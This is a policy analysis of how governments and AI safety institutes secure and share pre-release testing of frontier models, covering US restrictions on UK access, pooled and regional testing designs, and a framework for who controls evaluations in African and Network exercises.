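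Three weeks later the dispute spread to both OpenAI and Anthropic. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked the two companies not to give new models to UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. Politico attributed the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) describes the sourcing for the report. An unnamed senior US official told Politico that Washington wanted to secure American systems first and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. The White House did not reply to either outlet.

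Reports of the request are fairly credible because two independent news organisations reached officials in two governments. It is less clear how forceful the request was, since Politico described the White House as asking and Bloomberg described it as telling.

The timing also made a supposedly temporary hold more serious. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna all launched on 22 September, two days before the report (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). If American agencies test first and the release date stays the same, their tests can use up all the time available before release. The British institute then gets the model when the public does, even though no one has refused it access.

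The evidence for the reversal is stronger from the British side than from the American side. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had withdrawn the request. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions. The next day Narayan said on the record that Britain had worked with Washington to keep its early access. He did not list every model the institute was testing. The Indian Express reported that, when asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country that relies on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

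NDTV Profit reports in *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* that Narayan had lobbied for the change and credited a recent summit with King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together. Few of the governments that might join a hub or a pooled team could arrange a similar summit.

UK AISI seems to have kept its access since then, at least at OpenAI. On 1 December it published hacking results for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had put on general sale two weeks earlier. OpenAI said the institute had tested a pre-release version, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* (2026). One OpenAI model is weak evidence of a lasting arrangement, and it doesn't show whether Anthropic has returned to its earlier practice or what Washington would do if another serious jailbreak appeared.

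### What each design could still do after a veto

The June order and the September request were different kinds of veto. The order covered people by nationality and reached models already on sale, while the request concerned one institute and new models. A government planning to join any of the five designs should ask what would remain of that design after each kind of veto.

| Design | What a home government could stop | What could continue |
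|---|---|---|
| Pooled testing team | Access for all its members at once, or for any nationality it distrusts | Joint tests of open-weight models and shared scoring |
| Regional hub | Early access, and even the use of released closed models | Tests of open-weight models that the hub has already downloaded |
| Secondment | The visitor's access, or the whole host institute's | Training on open-weight models |
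| Shared compute | Queries to closed models, however much credit remains | Open-weight tests on processors outside that government's control |
| Sharing results | New findings, if no foreign institute can test the model | Use of findings already received, and sharing of others where contracts allow |

None of the designs preserves access to an unreleased model when the developer's home government objects. They differ in how much useful work can still be done after such an objection and in how many governments lose access at once.

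A pooled team is the design most vulnerable to a refusal. A developer would like having one counterpart, but one refusal would then cut off ten governments. Distrust of a single member could also block the whole team. A US official who was happy to admit Britain and Canada might reject it because of a third country. The founding agreement should let a smaller group test a model when the home government won't approve everyone, provided that group promises to share whatever findings it can. Excluded members would dislike this, but they would learn more than if nobody tested the model.

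The June order weakens the argument that hubs are safe because they plan to start with public models, since Fable 5 was already public when foreign users lost access to it. A hub halfway through a study of a closed model used in clinics would have had to stop. Hubs should keep some open-weight models on their own machines so that their staff always have something to work on.

An order like June's would affect secondees differently depending on their host country. A Ghanaian working at UK AISI would lose access along with her British colleagues. At the American centre, she would lose access while her American colleagues kept theirs, which would probably make her feel much more like an outsider.

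A remote facility in the United States might be easier for the US government to accept, because the model would stay in the country and American staff could run the tests. The wording of the order would determine whether sending in tasks and reading checked results counts as access by a foreign national, and the government could still block the results.

Sharing results is the design that works best under a rule like the one in September, which put American tests first but did not forbid sharing the results. The American centre could send its findings to partners as soon as it finished. But the design would then depend on the government that had imposed the restriction. If the United States insists on testing first, partners should ask for a deadline, after which they get either the model or a report. Two weeks would be enough for a round of automated tests. The United States could still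 refuse, but a deadline would keep a slow review from unintentionally shutting partners out.

### Legal duties

The EU has the clearest alternative to relying on developers' voluntary cooperation, because the AI Act sets out the Commission's powers to evaluate models and lets it use independent experts. RUSI contrasts this published legal basis with the classified threshold in the American executive order. A company can read the European rules and challenge the Commission's use of them.

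The June order did not test these powers, because the Commission could not enforce them until August. The events of September are more informative because the powers were in force by then. But Anthropic had offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, and European law gives the Commission little power over a product that nobody sells in Europe. Even where the law applies, a company facing a European demand and a conflicting American ban would have to defy one of them. It would probably obey the government with power over its staff and data centres.

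Legal duties therefore work best against a reluctant developer whose home government doesn't object. They would still be useful, since some developers will refuse for purely commercial reasons. Britain has no comparable power. In October its government was considering legislation on reporting serious AI incidents, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026), but a duty to report incidents would not require developers to hand over their models.

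### Making market access conditional on testing

Most countries are too small to impose such terms alone. In an article summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that countries impose them together. A group including India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's member states would let companies into its combined market only if they accepted agreed safety requirements, including testing before deployment and independent audits. The governments could also share test facilities and strengthen their research institutes.

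This is the most ambitious of the plans, and its logic is sound up to a point. A developer would lose little by ignoring Kenya, but would think harder about losing India, Japan and the EU together. The plan also has some political support to build on, since more than 30 political leaders had endorsed a call for closer coordination and an international AI agency by late October, though closing a market is much harder than endorsing a call.

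Leicht's argument about computing power is the best reply. A software company can serve one more customer for almost nothing, so it wants every market. An AI developer needs scarce processors for each additional user, so if it leaves one market, it can sell the same capacity in another.

The effect could be large. Suppose a coalition accounts for 30% of a developer's sales. If the developer left the coalition's market and had no other buyers, it would lose 30% of its revenue. If other customers bought 90% of the freed capacity at the same price, it would lose only 3%. In general, the share of revenue lost is *s*(1 − *r*), where *s* is the coalition's share of sales and *r* is the share of the freed capacity that the developer can resell at the same price. These numbers are hypothetical, but they show why a big market may have less power over AI companies than it had over software companies.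 The coalition's power would grow again if data centre capacity caught up with demand.

The developer might therefore withhold its model instead of submitting to tests. The coalition's hospitals and companies would lose a useful product, while criminals might still get hold of it elsewhere. Leicht gives a reason to expect this but no case in which foreign testing rules led a developer to withhold a model. The 2026 disputes aren't examples either, because Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview over what it could do, and the US government issued the June order. But they show that a developer can keep a model out of most of the world and stay in business, which makes the threat to withhold more believable.

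The coalition's threat to keep out untested models is less believable. When Anthropic restricted Mythos, Germany's central bank publicly called for European access to it, and a government can hardly promise to exclude a model that its central bank is requesting. A condition that applied only to public contracts would be more credible. A ministry could then refuse to buy an untested model without denying it to every bank in the country. The coalition would also have to agree on one set of tests, or it would recreate the overlapping requests that developers dislike.

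Leicht would rather have governments trade for access, offering American companies cheap or guaranteed energy for data centres in return for a contractual promise to keep supplying their best models. A company that broke the promise would have an expensive data centre without power. If Washington tried to restrict access, it would anger American investors.

That might suit a country with spare electricity and secure sites, but Leicht is writing about access for users, not testers, so a government would have to write early testing into the contract separately. The contract should also state what happens if the company's home government forbids delivery, since a company under a legal order will say it had no choice.

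### Useful expertise and other models

Expertise appeals to developers more than threats do, because they can learn something important from expert tests. Britain has relied heavily on this approach. For its December tests, UK AISI spent five months building "Zero Energy", a simulated company network, with help from the security company SpecterOps and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

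But this kind of leverage doesn't last long. The models solved the test the first time the institute used it, and GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours for one of its runs, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The institute's director had expected this series of tests to last much longer. An institute that relies on hacking tests for leverage will have to keep building harder ones, which few newcomers can afford. Newcomers would do better with tests that draw on knowledge developers can't easily buy, such as how mobile money fraud works in Kenya.

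Britain may help other governments get started. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he was opening UK AISI's expertise to other countries (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The offer could support secondments or shared results, but Britain can't promise other governments access to a model that belongs to an American company. In the same announcement Burnham was still asking companies to be transparent and work with the institute.

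Governments can also turn to other models, especially Chinese ones with open weights. ORF Middle East reports that in April DeepSeek priced its V4 models at about a seventh of the price of Claude Opus 4.7. Through that month, Chinese models handled more than 45% of the weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many different models, up from less than 2% in October 2024. American companies might make concessions to keep customers. But Leicht's argument applies here too, because a company short of processors can do without some customers.

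Switching suppliers doesn't free a country from the influence of a developer's home government either. China also claims authority over AI companies that have left the country. In April, it ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore. ORF Middle East expects American trade and security agencies to look more closely at foreign companies that build on Chinese models. Open weights don't reveal the training data and may contain a hidden backdoor.

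Open weights do give an institute a copy that no government can easily take back, and the institute can test it for years with full access to its internals. But it usually can't test the model before release unless the developer agrees, and once the weights are public, criminals can download them too. Open models trailed closed ones on hacking tasks by six to ten months through most of 2025, and the gap has since narrowed to between four and seven months. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models with hacking abilities like Astra's during 2027. An institute that had no part in testing Astra could use the months until then to write its tests and secure its machines.

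## Whether participants gain a say in what is tested

By the time a developer and its home government let a new institute take part in testing, other institutes may have already decided what the tests will measure. Some governments and researchers think the new institute should join anyway and gain influence over time. Others think taking part without control over the tests makes a country more dependent on whoever runs them.

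### Arguments for and against taking the seat

The first argument for joining is that few countries help govern AI at all. The World Internet Conference cites a UN count of participation in seven major AI governance initiatives. Only 7 of the UN's 193 members had taken part in all of them, and 118 had taken part in none.

Kenya was a founding member of the Network and the only one from Africa. Its technology envoy, Philip Thigo, said the Network would help members share knowledge and avoid fragmented governance, according to KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*. Orembo sees Kenya's membership as an encouraging first step, and argues that countries outside the Network give up a chance to shape its agenda and to test the foreign systems they import.

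Critics worry about dependency, which *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes as a cycle. Countries without enough computing power, data or specialists adopt AI systems that companies designed for other places. They then face pressure to follow rules that richer countries wrote, which often overlook local priorities. Attending more meetings doesn't break this cycle if someone else still sets the agenda. The researcher M.-T. Png called this the "paradox of participation", in which people from poorer countries formally take part but have no say over priorities or money.

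Governments also have a reason to exaggerate their influence. In February 2025, Thigo and Kenya's ICT minister wrote in *Kenya must take lead in shaping the future of AI* (Nation.Africa, 2025) that Kenya was "leading efforts to test AI models for bias" within the Network. Singapore, Japan and Britain led that month's language exercise, according to *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025). A record of who did what is therefore more useful than a participant's own account.

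### Who designs a test and who can run it

In November 2026 Adan and colleagues published such a record, using a framework of four questions:

- Power: who decides what a test measures, and who controls the resources it needs?
- Access: on what terms can an evaluator use those resources, and for how long?
- Adequacy: is the test rigorous, and does it suit the places where people will use the model?
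- Independence: can the evaluator choose what to test, publish the results and keep going without anyone else's approval?

Power over a test has two parts. Design authority is the power to decide which harms to test, which tasks to use, and how to score the results. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing power, data, money and model access that the test depends on. Adan and colleagues also divide design authority into two levels. An institute with content authority can contribute tasks or translations, but it needs framework authority to decide what counts as harm and how to score an answer.

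The possible ratings for independence are none, minimal, partial and high. An evaluator needs freedom to reach its own conclusions, the ability to run and repeat tests, and the means to continue over time. Being named on the report does not raise its rating.

Combining the two kinds of authority gives four configurations:

| | Controls the infrastructure | Does not control the infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
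| **Controls the design** | Constrained independence: money or staff set the main limits | Dependent innovation: the work stops if someone withdraws the resources |
| **Does not control the design** | Execution without design: runs tests that others wrote | Extractive collaboration: supplies data, labour or tasks for someone else's test |

Under the coding rules, an evaluator controls its infrastructure only if no provider can withdraw it at will. UK AISI doesn't meet that standard for unreleased models, as it found when it lost access in autumn 2026. A newcomer is unlikely to meet it either, so a more practical goal is to control the other parts of a test.

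### What the African projects controlled

Adan and colleagues chose their 12 African projects from more than 200 candidate sources, of which they examined 47 closely. Three researchers coded each project separately, then settled their differences by discussion.

| Configuration | Project | Independence of African participants |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Kenya's part in the language exercise | None |
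| | Kenya's part in the agent exercise | Minimal |
| | Georgia Tech study of medical models; Barcelona study of ultrasound scans | Not assessed, because no African author had a design or analysis role |
| Dependent innovation | Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench, which test models in African languages | Partial |
| | Critique of HealthBench; review of AI in African universities | Rated for their analysis only, because neither ran a model |
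| Constrained independence | Lelapa AI's language model | Partial |
| | Sunbird AI's speech recognition study; SAfriSenti's study of tweets | High |

The Georgia Tech study, done with Google Research, used herbal remedies from ten African countries to test medical models for cultural bias. The researchers took the remedies from published papers and World Health Organization guidelines. None of the authors had an African affiliation.

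The Masakhane community had much more control over Uhura, which it designed itself, though it relied on credits from OpenAI. Uhura consisted of two English test sets translated into six African languages, so it may have carried over assumptions from the English originals about which questions matter.

Adan and colleagues' main finding is that design authority alone never brought more than partial independence. Only Sunbird and SAfriSenti, which controlled both the design and the infrastructure, rated high for independence. This result follows partly from the definition of independence, which includes the ability to run and repeat tests. Adan and colleagues acknowledge this, and because they have so few cases, they call the finding a documented pattern, not a statistical result.

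The coding also appears inconsistent. The rules count free credits from a provider as partial infrastructure authority, and the researchers gave Lelapa's Microsoft credits that rating. Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench also relied on credits, but the researchers rated their infrastructure as external. Lelapa's venture funding may explain the difference. Applying the rule strictly would move the other three to constrained independence and leave only the two projects that ran no models under dependent innovation. The three would still be only partly independent, so the practical advice would not change much. A team with a grant or its own machines has more freedom than one using credits that a company can withdraw.

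Sunbird and SAfriSenti show that African teams can control an evaluation from start to finish, at least when it is cheap to run.

### Roles in the Network's three exercises

If scarce resources in Africa alone explained this pattern, the Network's wealthy members would have controlled both the design and the infrastructure of their joint exercises. To check this, Adan and colleagues coded each member's role in each exercise, which gave 29 records. Seven show no role because the report on the pilot names only the pilot's three leaders.

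| Institute | Exercises it led | Exercises in which it ran models | Exercises it led or designed new parts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| France | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In every exercise, the leading institutes also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Wealth didn't determine what the other participants did. Canada translated prompts, scored answers and wrote the analyses for Cantonese and Farsi, and Kenya's role was similar.

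Kenya's role grew between the two 2025 exercises. In February it scored and analysed answers in Kiswahili, and by July it was also writing fraud tasks and the simulated tools for them. Kenya was one of four institutes that contributed substantially to the design of the agent exercise without leading it, and the only one of the four with no documented model runs.

France's work shows why it matters whether participants can run models themselves. The exercise's original instructions asked the judge model to identify the type of task, although the testers already knew it. Seah and colleagues report that France wrote instructions that skipped this step and tried them on a full run with a model it hosted itself. South Korea tested Model A at 11 temperature settings, with five repeats at each. To try new judge instructions for Kiswahili, Kenya would apparently have to ask another institute to run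 them.

A country can do this kind of work without a fully established institute. Australia ran tests in both 2025 exercises, although it was still setting up its institute in May 2026. It drew on researchers from five organisations, including its national science agency and a university, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Kenya could try drawing on its own universities and technology companies in the same way.

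Adan and colleagues also point out that automated scoring in the agent exercise was worst for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, whose speakers had little control over the exercise. India is not a Network member. In the language exercise, however, the judge model did worst in Japanese even though Japan helped lead the exercise and ran its own tests, so control over a test evidently doesn't guarantee good scoring.

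Kenya's staff also influenced the published results, even though Kenya ran no models and worked within Singapore's scoring guide. Human verdicts determined the pass rates in the agent exercise, and each institute scored the answers in its own language. Institutes also discussed what should count as safe behaviour.

This evidence all comes from documents, which may describe the leaders' work more fully than anyone else's. Kenya or Canada might have run tests that nobody recorded. The documents also can't show whether an institute chose its role or had to accept it. Canada, for example, may have preferred translation and analysis. Adan and colleagues plan interviews that could help settle this. Kenya's part in two exercises appears in both data sets, so the Network's records are not an independent check on the African ones.

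Kenya's progress over five months somewhat supports the view that a seat is a first step. But the comparison covers only two exercises, and Adan and colleagues found no later exercise that had been published. That view will look much stronger if Kenya runs models in the next exercise, while the critics will have the better case if, in three years, Kenya is still writing tasks for other institutes to run.

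### Kenya and the five conditions

Adan and colleagues turn their framework into five conditions for a joint exercise or access programme, then check those conditions against Kenya's part in the agent exercise.

Each participant should lead the testing of at least one type of harm or group of tasks, including deciding how to score it. The exercise partly met this condition, because Kenya wrote tasks but did not set the scoring or lead a strand. Kenya's ten tasks were about 6% of the 156 in each language, so failing all ten instead of passing them all would lower an agent's overall pass rate by only about 6 percentage points.

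Participants should also get direct access to models and computing power. The exercise did not meet this condition, because Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform.

Access terms should be in writing and last for several years. It is unclear whether the exercise met this condition, because the public reports omit how long Kenya's access lasted and whether Kenya could renew it.

The tasks should reflect the participants' own risks, and organisers should check automated judges in each language. The exercise partly met these conditions. Kenya's tasks covered regional risks, and the organisers compared the automated judges with human scorers in Kiswahili, but the automated judges did badly.

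Finally, participants should be free to publish separately and to keep using the data and tools they helped build. Adan and colleagues say the exercise partly met this condition because Kenyan staff co-authored the report. This seems generous, since under their own rules credit alone does not raise independence. They found no documented right for Kenya to rerun the tests or reuse the materials.

The exercise therefore did not clearly meet any of the five conditions in full. The organisers could easily close most of the gaps in the next exercise by letting Kenya lead the fraud tests, putting its access terms in writing and allowing it to publish its own report on Kiswahili. Direct access would be harder to arrange, but one of the two models in the agent exercise had open weights, so Kenya could test a similar model without a developer's permission.

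Kenya is also looking for access outside the Network. In September 2026 it signed a declaration with Anthropic that covers AI safety and evaluation, among other subjects. One aim is to strengthen Kenya's capacity to take part in evaluating new technologies, according to KBC's *Kenya, Anthropic advance responsible AI collaboration*. But the two sides have announced no funding, computing power, tools or timetable (iAfrica, *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic*, 2026). If the agreement did bring direct access, Kenya would no longer need Singapore to run its tests on Anthropic's models. But it would depend on Anthropic for that access, which could make it harder to publish a critical result.

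### The five designs under the same conditions

The table below applies Adan and colleagues' conditions to all five designs, including pooled teams and hubs. Their study does not rate these designs, so the ratings are judgements about how each would probably work.

| Design | Newcomer leads some tests | Direct access to models and compute | Written, lasting terms | Tests fit local risks | Newcomer can publish and repeat tests |
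|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled testing team | If the founding agreement guarantees it | Through the team, but not at home | Yes, among the members | Partly | Only if no member can block a report |
| Regional hub | Yes, as a region | Yes, for public models | Yes, for its own machines and open models | Yes | Yes, if member governments can't interfere |
| Secondment | Only with a right to submit tasks | For the visitor, during the posting | Written, but short | Partly | No, unless the host agrees |
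| Shared compute | Yes | With credits, for public models | If grants last several years | Yes, if the fund also pays annotators | Yes, if donors can't interfere |
| Sharing results | Only with a right to submit tasks | No | Possibly | Only if the host tests the relevant harms | Can repeat some tests on public models |

Shared compute and regional hubs do best under these conditions, but mostly for models that are already public.

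A pooled team offers a better chance of influencing tests before release, though its members would have to compete for time. If ten members had an equal claim on a ten-day testing window, each would get one day. The team would probably do better to run a common set of tests on every model and let two or three members add their own, with different members choosing for each new model. The founding agreement should guarantee each member a turn, because otherwise the members with the most evaluators will tend to choose most of the tests.

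A regional hub could recreate the same inequality among its members. Segun and colleagues want an African institute to promote the continent's priorities abroad, and Wiaterek and colleagues hope regional capacity will make Africa a contributor to global AI governance. But if Kenya hosted the institute and ran all its models, São Tomé and Príncipe could end up in much the same position as Kenya did in the agent exercise. Each member should therefore have a chance to lead some tests.

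The host can also be a small country. Eswatini has launched an AI standards centre that aims to help African businesses and reduce dependence on outside assessments (Omelo, *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre*).

Seconding staff and sharing results give newcomers the least control. A right to submit tasks would help, but it would give them authority only over test content, which Kenya already had in the agent exercise. The host should also let them write the scoring rules for their own tasks. This would require very little of the host and would let a health ministry, for example, count an otherwise correct answer with the wrong dose as a failure.

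### Whether frontier models are the wrong target

Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) argue in *Open Veins of AI Auditing* that in much of the world the most serious harms come from systems other than frontier models. If so, more control over frontier tests is of limited use there. They count fewer than twenty outside audits and assessments published over the past decade on systems in use across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia, even though researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone.

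Eticas, the audit organisation behind the paper, gives the example of a Latin American government's child-welfare model that it examined in 2019 and 2020. The model used 280 variables to score 3.9 million children for risk, and local offices used the scores to decide which children to prioritise.

The model's reported accuracy score was 0.94, where 1 means that it ranks every child at risk above every child who is not. But it predicted whether a child would enter a protection programme that involved separation from their family, which happened to only about 3 in 1,000 children. At the threshold that triggered alerts, the model identified 73% of these children.

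If those rates held for all 3.9 million children, about 11,700 would enter the programme and the model would miss roughly 3,200 of them. The suggested alerts would cover the 5% of children with the highest scores, or 195,000, so fewer than one alert in twenty would concern a child who entered the programme.

The auditors also questioned the outcome the model predicted, which was entry into the programme. Its developers had chosen this outcome because it was the easiest to predict, but many children suffer serious harm without entering the programme. The model also scored 16- and 17-year-olds, although its training data did not include them. Testing the latest frontier model would not reveal any of these problems.

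Galdon Clavell and Magaard have a commercial interest in this argument, because Eticas has an arm that sells audits. They also miscount the Network's members as eleven and exaggerate how narrow its institutes' work is. They list biological and cyber risks, loss of control and election interference as the institutes' concerns, but the joint exercises also covered fraud, privacy and violent crime. The main objection still holds, because those exercises tested models, not the services that governments build with them.

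The best reply is that many new services depend on models from the companies whose frontier models evaluators test. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe thirteen systems that Eticas assessed in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. Five were chatbots or similar tools, including one that gives farming advice in Kenya and India, and they say that systems in this group run on foundation models governed from abroad. If a ministry finds that its chatbot gives dangerous advice in Kiswahili, it can add a filter or switch the service off, but it usually can't retrain the underlying model. A test before the model's release might catch the fault before it reached every service built on that model.

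Having a say in what is tested will matter more as more public services rely on the same few models. In May 2026 Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced a $200 million partnership for health, education and economic mobility programmes in low- and middle-income countries. Galdon Clavell and Magaard fear the partnership will leave many services dependent on one company's model. If they are right, governments will need to test both that model and the services built on it.

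But the reply doesn't help with the child-welfare model, or with the landslide warnings and crop maps that Eticas also assessed. A government with only a few evaluators should probably start with the systems that already affect its citizens. If several services built on the same model show the same fault, the government can turn that fault into a task for an institute with early access to run.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard want funders to require an independent evaluation of any AI system they support, with the cost included in the budget. They estimate that about a dozen institutions provide most of the dedicated money for AI in development, and they know of none that makes evaluation a binding condition of funding.

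A government that gains control over testing may use it to hide bad results. Eticas delivered its child-welfare report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never published it. Evaluators should get a written guarantee that they can publish their results before they start work, even when they work for their own government.
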